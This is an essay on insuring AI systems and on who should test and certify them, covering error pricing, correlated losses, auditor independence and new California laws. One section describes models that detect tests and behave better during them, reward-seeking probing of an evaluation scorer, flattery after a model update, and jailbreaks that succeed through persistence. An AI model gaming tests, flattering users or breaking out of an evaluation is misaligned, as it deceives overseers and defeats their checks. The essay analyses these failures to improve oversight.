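Prosiegel describes the insurer as covering "errors above expectation". Suppose a factory's camera system has been catching 97 percent of defective parts and its maker guarantees 95 percent. If 10,000 defective parts come through in a year, the system should miss about 300, and the guarantee allows 500. Chance alone would practically never push misses above 500, since the standard deviation is only about 17, so the insurer is covering the risk that something changes. The factory might start making parts from a different metal, so the camera sees images unlike its training data (covariate shift). Or its customers might begin rejecting small scratches they used to accept, so the right answer changes for the same image (concept drift). If detection fell to 92 percent,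 the system would miss 800 parts, and at $100 each the insurer would owe $30,000 for the 300 beyond the guarantee.

The insurer can also influence how such a system fails. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) explains that a classifier's errors depend on an adjustable threshold. A scanner that flags a tumour at 20 percent probability misses fewer tumours than one set to 50 percent, but sends more healthy patients for further tests. A liability insurer could require the lower threshold if missed tumours lead to much larger claims than unnecessary tests do.

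Bellcourt's agent is harder to insure this way because guests can ask it anything and nobody checks most of its answers. A mistake might cost anywhere from $50 to $500,000. Munich Re says it can insure any kind of model, including generative AI, so the difficulty comes more from the task than from the technology. A language model that sorts invoices into ten categories would suit the method well. Munich Re considers this coverage suited to frequent, small losses.

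### When the agent no longer matches its test

**Model updates** can change an agent's behaviour even when the company using it changes nothing. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change about a week later after people complained that it flattered users and reinforced their delusions. An agent that automatically used the latest version could have changed and changed back between two quarterly tests. A company may also have to switch models at short notice. CSIS notes that the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in 2026. Customers who lost access would have needed a replacement that their insurer had not tested.

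**Attackers adapt** even when the agent stays the same. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic restricted access so that defenders could fix their systems first, but a security test from March would not have included such attacks. Attackers without such a model can still succeed by persisting. Trout and colleagues say an agent's refusals often hold on the first prompt and weaken by the tenth, so a test of single prompts will overstate its resistance.

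**Leaked tests** are another danger. If test questions and their answers end up in a model's training data, the model may repeat the answers without being able to handle similar questions. Models can memorize text. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted works from several companies' models, with very different results that seemed to depend mainly on each company's safeguards. This is a good reason for insurers to keep their tests private and replace them often, though it doesn't show that any insurer's tests have leaked. If Bellcourt's model had seen 4,500 of the 5,000 questions, only the other 500 would help predict how it would handle new customers, and the upper bound would rise from 0.06 to 0.6 percent.

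**Models that recognize a test** and behave better during it would cause the same problem. Suppose an agent gives false answers in one of every 1,000 real conversations. If it detects nine out of ten tests and never gives a false answer in those, it has a 61 percent chance of passing all 5,000 tests. An agent that detected every test would always pass, however many tests were run. The insurer's best defence is to check a random sample of real conversations as well.

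In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. This is different from behaving well only under observation, but it is another reason not to assume that a score measures what the tester intended. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) attributes the breach to weakened safeguards and failed containment, which an insurer could have inspected without relying on a score.

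### A thousand policies, one cause

To price a portfolio, an insurer needs to know how correlated its customers' losses are, even if it can estimate each customer's risk perfectly. Suppose it sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million loss. Its expected payout is $10 million a year whether or not the losses are correlated. If they are independent, the standard deviation is about $3 million. If all the insured AI agents fail together or not at all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, and the standard deviation is about $100 million.

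The insurer has to be able to pay in the bad years. If losses are independent, $20 million would cover almost any year, which is $10 million more than the insurer expects to pay. If losses are fully connected, it needs $990 million more than it expects to pay. If investors charge 5 percent a year for putting that extra money at risk, this adds $500 to the price of each policy in the independent case and almost $50,000 in the connected one. The expected loss is $10,000 per policy, so most customers would refuse to pay the higher price.

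An insurer would get little warning from claims records, because the connected portfolio has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a claim and would look very profitable during that time.

Real portfolios fall between these extremes. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply models for more than 80 percent of business AI use. If the insurer divided its policies equally among three suppliers whose failures were independent, the standard deviation would still be about $57 million. Many companies keep a second supplier's model as a backup. A backup helps during an outage, which everyone notices, but not when a model starts giving plausible wrong answers.

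A fault can also affect many people through a single customer. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (Ge and Zhu, 2023) cites average times for reading a CT scan of 0.744 minutes for an AI system and 3.623 minutes for a doctor. Ten such machines with the same flaw could misdiagnose almost 50 times as many patients as one doctor in the same period. In the paper's model, the loss grows in proportion to the number of users.

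Other things that could cause many losses at once include cloud outages, flaws in widely used software tools, court rulings that expand liability, and malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent. Researchers have demonstrated self-spreading attacks, but Trout and colleagues report that none had caused a major loss by July 2026. Trout and colleagues consider accumulation risk low or manageable for now but expect that to change quickly.

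Insurers currently manage this risk with low limits and exclusions. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by the underlying model, such as outages and hallucinations. This removes the risk that all of an insurer's customers share, but it could also exclude the loss Larkfield wanted to insure. If the agent invented the cancellation terms, the insurer could blame the model, and Larkfield would have to argue that its own instructions or an out-of-date list caused the error. An adjuster might settle the dispute by rerunning the school's question on the model alone and examining the agent's logs.

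### Better evidence for the next premium

Trout and colleagues propose an insurance system with eight parts: incident data, research on accumulation risk, standards, contract wording, risk selection, pricing, monitoring, and incident response and claims handling. Pricing depends on the other seven because each supplies or limits part of the premium.

Incident reports would show which failures actually harm people. Trout and colleagues want governments to require reports of severe incidents and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to collect others anonymously. CSIS also proposes an incident database at the institute, modelled on the one where pilots and other aviation workers report mistakes, and calls it the cheapest of its four recommendations. Voluntary reports will miss a lot because an agent that gives wrong answers often appears to be working normally, and because insurers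 have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information from people who might sue.

Insurers could also pool their claims. American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists began doing this after premiums rose in the 1970s. Their Closed Claims Project studied confidential claims files to find safer practices, and doctors who adopted them paid 15 to 25 percent less for insurance. Deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. The project probably contributed to the fall, but equipment and training changed over the same period, and these figures include no comparison group.

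The usefulness of pooled AI claims data will depend on what insurers record. Trout and colleagues argue that AI data lose their value within months, so an insurer gains little by keeping them secret. If so, old data are also a poor guide to next year's losses, even if everyone shares them. The relationship between test failures and later claims might last longer. If agents that fail twice as often in tests also produce twice as many claims, insurers can use that relationship to price new models too. To find it, they need each system's test results and the number of tasks it performed. The report's preliminary list of what the database should contain includes neither, and both should be near the top.

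Insurers can use scenario models to estimate losses that claims records cannot show. An insurer might ask what would happen if one supplier's model gave wrong financial advice for three days, then estimate how many of its customers would be affected and what each claim would cost. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use such exercises to estimate the loss they should expect to exceed once in 100 or 250 years. The probabilities would be little more than informed guesses. Counting how many customers depend on the same model is much easier, and an insurer can use the count to limit its exposure without knowing how likely the model is to fail.

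AI insurers could monitor customers' systems during the policy, as some cyber insurers do. A model supplier could tell the insurer which version a customer uses, whether its content filters are on, and how often the customer's agent makes payments. The insurer could then order a new test on the day a customer switches models. Customers would have to agree to share this information, and the supplier would be giving evidence about failures its own model might have caused.

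### Is a price the insurer will stand behind enough?

Weil, a law professor, argues that insurers can price the risk of an AI catastrophe without knowing its precise probability. They need "only a price they are prepared to stand behind", set cautiously where evidence is thin. He points out that insurers covered satellite launches before there was a record of losses and nuclear reactors before any had melted down.

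He is right that insurers can sell coverage this way. Bellcourt's insurer can charge $70,000 without knowing whether the agent will fail 200 times or 600. A cautious price can also encourage testing, because better evidence reduces the insurer's uncertainty and therefore the extra charge, which Weil calls a tax on opacity. In the example, 45,000 more tests lowered that charge by up to $26,000, although the agent stayed the same. Bellcourt earned this discount by measuring its failures. To reward Bellcourt for preventing them, the insurer would have to offer a further discount for a lower failure rate.

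That further discount requires the insurer to know how much safer one customer is than another. Adding the same large margin to everyone's premium would have the same effect as Medlow's flat premium. To vary the discount, the insurer needs evidence that certain tests or safeguards are associated with fewer claims, but it doesn't need precise probabilities. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineers' safety reports, which suggests that expert inspection can support large discounts even when accidents are rare.

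An insurer's willingness to sell at a price is also weak evidence that the price is right. Cyber insurers kept selling policies at their original prices until ransomware losses forced them to raise premiums. Nuclear insurers did better. In the 1970s or earlier, they estimated that a serious accident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report at the time estimated once in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. For $100 million of coverage, the insurers' estimate implies an expected loss of $250,000 a year per reactor, compared with $5,000 under the government's. An insurer that based its price on the government's estimate could have sold policies for years before an accident exposed the mistake.

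Weil accepts that his argument does not cover the most extreme losses. A large enough catastrophe would leave the insurer unable to pay in full, so the size of the worst outcomes hardly affects the premium it will accept.

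## Who chooses and pays the tester

An insurer that sets prices from test results needs testers with no reason to favor the system. In AI, the company being tested usually hires the tester. Brundage and colleagues report that testers of the most capable general-purpose models get most of their money from philanthropy and from the companies that build those models. They also depend on these companies for access, so a harsh report could keep them from examining the next model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between testers and developers, even as six AI companies promised the White House that they would work with outside auditors.

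Insurers could hire the testers instead, or one company could both test an AI system and pay when it fails. Older industries have tried all of these arrangements.

### Shipowners and their surveyors

In the 1760s, marine insurers who met at Lloyd's coffee house in London began publishing a register that graded ships by their condition. Shipowners who thought the grades unfair started a rival register in 1799. The two merged in 1834 to form Lloyd's Register, which insurers, shipowners and merchants governed together.

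Lloyd's Register is now one of about a dozen large classification societies. A society publishes rules for hulls and machinery, checks a ship's design and construction, and then surveys the ship every year, much more thoroughly every fifth year. A ship that meets the rules is "in class". The shipowner chooses the society, pays its fees and can switch to another.

Hull insurers, which cover damage to the ship itself, rely heavily on these surveys. Under the Institute Time Clauses of 1983, a standard set of London policy terms, coverage ends automatically if a ship loses its class or if its owner changes classification society without the insurer's written consent. The consent rule is a sensible defence against owners who shop for a lenient surveyor, but it works only if the insurer asks why the owner wants to change.

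The tanker *Erika*, built in 1975, moved from the French classification society Bureau Veritas to the Italian classification society RINA in 1998. In November 1999 a RINA surveyor found corrosion on board but let the ship sail, with closer measurements of the steel due in January. On 12 December the ship broke in two in a storm off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. A Paris court convicted RINA in 2008, together with the oil company Total and the ship's owner and manager, and set damages at €192 million. France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

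One sinking cannot show that being paid by the owner made RINA lenient. Bureau Veritas also had an owner as its client, and it had kept the same ship in class for years. But the insurers had little reason to check the surveyors' work, because an old tanker's hull is worth little and an international treaty capped the owner's pollution liability, which its insurer covered, at about €13 million.

The European Union responded in 2001 with a rule for ships that change classification society. The old society must tell the new one about overdue surveys and repairs, and the new society may not issue certificates until the owner has dealt with them. The same rule could stop AI companies from escaping a bad result by changing testers.

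### Credit ratings before 2008

Weil and Zeltser both compare AI certification to credit ratings. Until the early 1970s, investors paid the large American rating agencies for their opinions of bonds. The agencies then began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. By the 2000s, a bank that had packaged mortgages into securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary rating and hire the one whose rating it liked best.

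The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, found that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83 percent of them. The agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. An agency paid by investors might therefore have made many of the same mistakes, but the fees Moody's received from issuers gave it little reason to look for them.

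Better evidence on the effect of payment comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment with 473 factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the rules for about half of them. Those factories' auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund, and a second team repeated some of their measurements. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

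The experiment shows that the same kind of auditor, measuring the same chimneys, can report much more honestly under different terms. Because it changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fee alone.

### The insurers' crash tests

American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959 and still fund it. The institute buys most of its test cars from dealers and publishes its ratings. A car company cannot keep a model out of the tests, choose the tester or suppress a bad result.

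In 2012 the institute introduced the small-overlap crash test. A car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a rigid barrier with only the outer quarter of its front, on the driver's side, much as it might hit a tree or a pole. The barrier misses the main beams that absorb the energy of a head-on crash, and can push the front wheel back into the driver's footwell. Most cars already did well in the older frontal tests, but of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury cars to take the new one, two earned the top rating of "good", one was "acceptable", and eight were "marginal" or "poor".

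Car companies responded quickly. By 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a "good" rating. The institute later found that drivers of cars rated "good" were about 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". Cars with better ratings may also be safer in other ways, so the redesigns may not explain the whole difference.

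Some companies had strengthened only the side the institute tested. In 2016 it ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with "good" driver-side ratings, and only one did equally well. The institute began rating the passenger side the following year. Insurers' funding kept the tester independent but did not stop companies from designing for the test. An AI company could similarly fix the weaknesses a tester looks for and leave the others.

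Nearly every US state requires drivers to carry liability insurance. Insurers pay for crashes, so they want to know which cars are dangerous. Weil thinks this arrangement is a better model for frontier AI than having testers who answer to the developers.

Part of this approach transfers easily to AI. An insurer could test Larkfield's booking agent through the travel agency's website without asking anyone's permission. But nobody can buy a frontier developer's internal records or unreleased models on the open market. Brundage and colleagues argue that a serious audit needs confidential material, including training processes and interviews with staff. An insurer could get this material only by making access a condition of coverage, which would work only if the developer wanted the coverage.

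### AIUC tests and insures

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser warns that customers choose the auditors, who compete for repeat business. He has seen promises of "fast and easy" audits damage the credibility of SOC 2, a common report on how companies protect their customers' data.

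He considers AIUC's own combination of roles even more important. He cites Zack Korman, who argues that it creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC could write requirements that its customers already meet, pass them in its own tests and then sell them a policy. Its founders reply that selling insurance gives AIUC the opposite incentive, because it would bear the losses on badly chosen agents.

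The founders' reply is a good one if AIUC keeps enough of the losses. Suppose it will earn $50,000 from certifying an agent and selling the policy. The agent has a weakness that a strict test would reveal, and that weakness adds $200,000 to the expected claims. The premium does not reflect it. (These figures are invented.)

| AIUC's share of claims | Its share of the extra claims | Its gain or loss from certifying the agent |
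|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $200,000 | Loss of $150,000 |
| 25 percent | $50,000 | Breaks even |
| 10 percent | $20,000 | Gain of $30,000 |
| None | $0 | Gain of $50,000 |

ElevenLabs did not state AIUC's actual share of the risk when it announced its policy, and neither does Zeltser, but it is probably small for the largest claims. AIUC launched in 2025 with $15 million from investors and offers up to $50 million of coverage. Unless it has since raised far more, it could not pay a $50 million claim by itself, so its partner insurers must carry most of the risk on the largest claims.

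Those partners have the incentive the founders describe. They could ask for the failure rates behind each certificate, repeat some of the tests themselves or stop backing AIUC's policies if claims are too high. Losing their backing could ruin AIUC, so it has a reason to be careful even if it bears none of the losses. But if serious failures are rare, AIUC could certify weak agents for years before its partners noticed.

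Hartford Steam Boiler also inspected and insured the same objects, but as an insurance company, it paid claims from its own funds. AIUC could make its case much stronger by publishing the percentage of each claim it pays. An underwriter or a customer could then do the calculation in the table with real figures.

### The case for licensed verifiers

Several lawmakers want to create a market for testers that doesn't depend on insurance. Governments would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI developers against safety outcomes the government sets. For example, a government might require that a model give no useful help to someone building a biological weapon, and each IVO would decide how to test for that.

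Weil traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst. In Hadfield's version, which she calls "regulatory markets", developers would have to buy oversight from a private regulator, and the government would hold that regulator to account for the results. Ball calls his version "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit, has turned it into model legislation.

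The case for private verifiers rests on the premise that legislators and agencies understand AI less well than the companies that build it, and that a rule written today may be out of date next year. A private verifier can hire specialists and change its tests without waiting for a legislature. Competition among verifiers is supposed to keep them efficient and up to date.

CSIS also wants governments to license IVOs, but mainly to help insurers. An IVO could check which models a customer uses and whether the customer's safeguards exist, and the insurer could use the IVO's report to decide on coverage and price. CSIS also wants governments to speed up work on the standards, since IVOs need definite criteria to check against.

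### Weil's objection

Competition could also make IVOs worse. Weil argues that if developers choose their own IVO, lenient ones will take customers from strict ones, as with the rating agencies. Supporters answer that the government can revoke the licence of an IVO that passes everyone. But officials would have to judge the technical work themselves to know that an IVO had been too lenient, and if they could do that reliably, there would be much less need for IVOs.

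That dilemma is real but less severe than he suggests. In Gujarat, the second team only had to repeat a sample of the measurements. A small government office might likewise catch careless IVOs by repeating a sample of their tests, even if it couldn't examine every model itself. This would be harder when the verdict depends on judgement, such as whether a developer's safety culture is good enough.

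Supporters of IVOs cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which manufacturers pay, as a precedent. Weil gives two reasons why UL's success doesn't show that developer-paid testing would work for AI. People who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want an accurate label, whereas a rogue AI model may harm people who never bought anything from its developer. He also says UL earned its reputation while it answered to fire insurers.

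By 1912, however, manufacturers were probably already paying most of UL's running costs, while insurers kept their influence through its board and councils. Who controls the verdict may therefore matter more than who pays. A law could let developers pay an IVO and still give their insurers a say in whether it approves those developers.

### Insurers as verifiers

Weil would replace the IVO with an insurer. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would assess the risk before setting a price and monitor it during the policy. The insurer could employ the same specialists as an IVO or hire an independent testing firm. That firm would work for a client that loses money if the assessment is wrong.

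The government's job would also be easier. It would set minimum coverage and make sure insurers could pay claims, as it already does for other kinds of insurance, but it would not have to decide which models are safe. Developers would not get legal immunity for passing the tests.

Under this plan, the developer still chooses its insurer. The plan's advantage is that an insurer that underprices the risk can expect to pay for it in claims, whereas an IVO that passes a dangerous model keeps its fee. But because there are only a few frontier developers, an insurer might accept weak evidence to win one as a customer. Most cyber insurers relied on questionnaires even though they had their own money at stake.

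Weil accepts that bearing the risk is not enough. He wants the developer to pay part of each loss and the insurer to hold enough capital for the losses it covers. Because premiums barely reflect the most extreme catastrophes, he would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false assessments, and keep public oversight of these extreme risks.

His plan and the CSIS plan are more compatible than the dispute over IVOs suggests. An insurer could hire a licensed IVO, so that the insurer gets a qualified tester and the IVO gets a client that wants accurate results. Weil and Ball are among the many co-authors of *Frontier AI Auditing*, along with staff from AIUC and Fathom. In it, Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals for auditing services" but recommend no payment model, because they found little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

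### Connecticut and Congress

Connecticut passed an AI law in spring 2026 that sets up a multi-year pilot scheme. According to Weil, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO's certificate would help a company in court but would not protect it completely.

Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House in July 2026. It would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed IVOs, which would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal officials. The developers would typically select and pay the IVOs. Weil thinks Congress could amend the bill to require insurance.

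### What California enacted

California's legislature passed a heavily rewritten version of SB 813 at the end of August 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. Weil had written in July that the bill had failed. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Fathom sponsored the bill, AI safety groups supported it and technology trade associations opposed it.

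An early version of SB 813 contained a partial liability shield. If a model injured someone or damaged property while it was certified, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

Such a presumption could lower premiums without preventing any accidents. Suppose a developer's models injure ten people a year, who each sue for $100,000. If six win in court, the insurer pays $600,000. If only three win because of the presumption, the insurer pays $300,000 and can offer a large discount for the certificate, although the models still injure ten people.

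The legislature removed the presumption. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit under one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law firm's summary, says the meaning of that phrase is unclear but that courts may count an audit in a company's favour. An insurer might give a small discount for an audit, but a large one would be unwise before courts have ruled on the wording.

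The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO. It directs the state's Government Operations Agency to write the criteria for designating IVOs and to plan for suspending any that misrepresent their work or have serious conflicts of interest. The agency must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors can misuse that kind of influence, as the steel companies did when they packed the vote on plastic conduit, but here the agency makes the final decision.

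The criteria in SB 813 allow an IVO to charge the company it assesses market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. This rule addresses one of the rating agencies' problems, since an IVO would earn the same whether the company passed or failed. It doesn't stop a company that fails from hiring a different IVO the next year.

AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, covers a wider group. From January 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the state. Mondaq lists the independence rules:

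- An auditor may not take a job if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
- It may not evaluate its own earlier work.
- It may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company in the previous 12 months.

Auditors also may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, according to CalMatters. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

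These rules would not apply to an AIUC-1 certificate unrelated to compliance with state law. If AIUC wanted to do audits that the law covers, its help in closing a customer's gaps could count as earlier work. An insurer would face a different question, because it has a large financial interest in the company it assesses. Weil would say that this interest makes the insurer more objective, but California's law is unclear on this point.

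Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, points out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

California may soon go further. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved the deadline for the IVO criteria forward to May 2027 and set a December 2027 deadline for work on the registry. It also asked for advice on whether to require large frontier developers to host IVOs in their offices. The resulting recommendations, on which Hadfield advised, came out in November but are not yet law. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they call for state safety standards and compulsory independent testing throughout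 a model's training, development and use.

Compulsory testing would guarantee work for the IVOs, but they would still have to please developers if developers chose them. California could instead assign IVOs at random from its approved list and pay them from an industry levy, much as the Gujarat experiment did with its auditors. Brundage and colleagues include industry levies and regulator-run funds among the options that deserve study.

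## Where insurers' interests and the public's diverge

Weil wants insurers to oversee AI testing because they lose money if a test misses a danger. But they lose only what their policies pay out, so an insurer gains from a precaution only if it costs less than the claims it prevents. A more expensive precaution can still benefit the public if it costs less than all the harm it prevents, including harm that never leads to a claim. Even Ben-Shahar and Logue, who favour regulation by insurers, concede in *Outsourcing Regulation* that the two interests sometimes conflict.

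### Harm without liability

Medlow, the invented company whose AI agent schedules chemical deliveries, can spend $120,000 a year on testing to cut the chance of a spill that would cause $10 million in harm from 4 percent to 2 percent. Suppose courts would award only $5 million after a spill, because the rest of the harm is illness that neighbours can't trace to Medlow and damage to a river that nobody owns.

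| | All harm | Harm that courts make Medlow pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one spill | $10 million | $5 million |
| Expected yearly cost without testing | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected yearly cost with testing | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Saving from testing | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Saving minus the cost of testing | $80,000 | −$20,000 |

An insurer that prices the risk perfectly would cut Medlow's premium by $100,000 for testing, and Medlow declines to test. Testing would pay for itself only if courts awarded at least $6 million, or 60 percent of the harm. Weil and Mackenzie Arnold point out in their comments for the Institute for Law & AI that compulsory insurance would not help, because the premium would still not reflect harm for which nobody is held liable.

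It can be hard to prove which company caused an injury, as it was with the drug DES. American women took it during pregnancy from the 1940s until 1971, and some of their daughters later developed cancer. About 200 companies had made it, and few daughters could show whose pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let them sue the main manufacturers, each of which would pay according to its market share.

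AI can make the cause even harder to find. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. The paper also points to harms such as election interference, which can affect millions of people without causing any of them an injury that a court would recognize.

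The best reply is that courts adapt, as California's did when it divided damages for the drug DES by market share. Seven families sued AI developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). These families at least know which chatbot their relatives used. Market-share damages would work badly for AI, because every company's DES was the same drug, whereas one developer's model may be much safer than another's.

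### Less liability without less harm

An insurer can also save money by making its customers harder to sue. Employment practices liability insurance covers employers against claims of discrimination, harassment and wrongful dismissal. In *Legal Intermediaries*, Talesh (2015) studied how insurers and their advisers teach employers to comply with the law. He attended four industry conferences, interviewed 29 people there, and analysed webinars and loss-prevention manuals.

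Some of the advice was about winning in court. A performance improvement plan tells struggling employees what to change and what will happen if they don't. Conference speakers discouraged employers from giving one to employees they might dismiss, especially those who had complained. One speaker called the plans "bad for litigation" because jurors see them as a set-up. When employers follow this advice, employees who could have improved get no warning.

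In 2013 the Supreme Court narrowed the definition of a supervisor in harassment cases, which made employers liable for fewer people's conduct. In response, advisers told employers to name fewer supervisors and to avoid training many employees in ways that might suggest they were supervisors. This lowers the employer's liability, but the untrained employees may still harass people.

About 25 states restrict insurance for punitive damages or intentional acts. Insurers get around the restrictions with clauses that apply the law of the state most favourable to coverage, or with separate policies sold in Bermuda. Talesh thinks this weakens civil rights law. It might not do so if premiums rose steeply for employers likely to face punitive damages, but a flat premium would remove much of the deterrent.

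Insurers also gave employers legal hotlines, training materials and audits of their workplace policies. Talesh accepts that these services may improve compliance, but he has no data on what employers did with the advice, so his study of what the industry teaches cannot show whether workplaces became more or less fair.

*Employment Practices Liability Insurance and Ex Post Moral Hazard* (Meyers and Hersch, 2021) argues that this insurance mostly poses little threat to the goals of employment law. Meyers and Hersch mainly worry that it often covers misconduct that senior managers knew about. For example, insurers agreed to pay for the Weinstein Company's liability even though Harvey Weinstein's harassment was widely known there. Such coverage rewards managers for hiding misconduct, so Meyers and Hersch want a company to pay more of the damages itself when its senior managers were involved.

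Cyber insurance has a similar problem with written evidence. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and other specialists for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). After a data breach, a lawyer often directs the technical investigation to keep its findings confidential in court. Lawyers frequently told investigators to leave out recommendations for better security, or not to write a final report. Cyber insurers often refer their customers to these lawyers.

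An AI insurer could have the same incentive. Suppose its customers face ten similar claims a year, each costing $50,000. Written reports on what went wrong would prevent one of the ten, but would also give the other nine victims better evidence and raise their claims to $60,000 each. The insurer's costs would rise from $500,000 to $540,000, so it would prefer no reports. The extra $10,000 per claim only moves existing loss from the victims to the insurer.

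If the reports prevented two claims instead of one, the insurer would pay $480,000, so it would want the reports. An insurer that keeps its customers for years, as a mutual usually does, has more reason to want them. But a claims department can measure what a damaging report costs much more easily than it can count the accidents that reports prevent. An AIUC employee writing for the Institute for Law & AI asks whether AI insurers will spread good practices or "merely shield their policyholders from liability with legal maneuvering".

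### Harm that surfaces after the policy ends

In 1918 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the life insurer Prudential, reported that American and Canadian life insurers generally refused to cover asbestos workers. Life insurers had reason to notice the danger because they would have to pay if an insured worker died young. The insurers that covered asbestos manufacturers' liability had less reason, because few workers could sue successfully and the cancer mesothelioma typically appears 20 to 50 years after exposure.

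A federal appeals court upheld a worker's product liability award against asbestos manufacturers in 1973, and courts later made insurers pay under policies they had sold decades earlier. RAND, a research institute, estimated that 730,000 people had filed claims by 2002 and that the litigation had cost about $70 billion. Insurers paid much of that, but too late to protect people who had inhaled the fibres in the 1940s.

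In the 1980s, liability insurers added asbestos exclusions and used claims-made policies more often. These policies cover only claims that victims bring while the policy is in force. Testudo's AI policy is also claims-made. Suppose a hospital's AI system misses slow-growing tumours in 2026, the hospital changes insurers in 2027, and the patients learn of the mistake in 2030. The 2026 insurer pays nothing unless the hospital has bought an extension, so that insurer gained little by testing the system for such errors.

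A new insurer can ask about past mistakes before it takes over, and the prospect of a higher premium may keep the hospital careful. But both the insurer and the hospital may still be unaware of the missed tumours. Lawsuits add further delay. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that several years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, by which time the company may have replaced its AI system many times.

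### Standards that plaintiffs can use

Courts treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. This gives an insurer a reason to keep those standards easy to meet. If it covers 100 companies and publishes a standard that only 30 of them meet, it makes the other 70 easier to sue. AIUC-1 has no pass mark for false answers. If it set one at 99 percent, a victim's lawyer could use the standard against any company whose agent scored 97 percent. There is no evidence that AIUC left out the number for this reason.

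But judges can reject an industry's standards. In March 1928, two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and few tug companies supplied radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

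An insurer that keeps its standards low to avoid lawsuits therefore takes a risk. The risk is small, though, if judges and juries lack the expertise to say that a whole industry tests its AI badly. A court didn't need engineering expertise to see that a tug captain needed a weather forecast.

### Property before life

The first standards of the insurers' National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) were for sprinklers. On 25 March 1911, a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 workers on the upper floors of a supposedly fireproof building, which survived. The owners had locked one of the exits, which helped to prevent theft but trapped the workers.

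The owners' fire insurance paid for their property, while families who sued over the deaths settled for about $75 each. New York's highest court had struck down the state's compulsory workers' compensation law the day before the fire. The NFPA set up a committee on safety to life in 1913 and published its Building Exits Code in 1927, 31 years after the association was founded.

Insurers did not start with measures such as a second staircase, which helps people escape but does little to protect a warehouse full of cloth. This history does not support the harsher criticism that they sacrificed lives to save buildings, because sprinklers and fire doors protect people as well as stock, and the NFPA responded within about two years.

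Insurers do care about injuries when they have to pay for them. Under workers' compensation, an employer's insurer pays for injuries whoever was at fault. According to the Cato Institute version of Ben-Shahar and Logue's article, this system reduces injuries more effectively than fault-based lawsuits or direct regulation, and there is some direct evidence that adjusting premiums to claims has made large workplaces safer.

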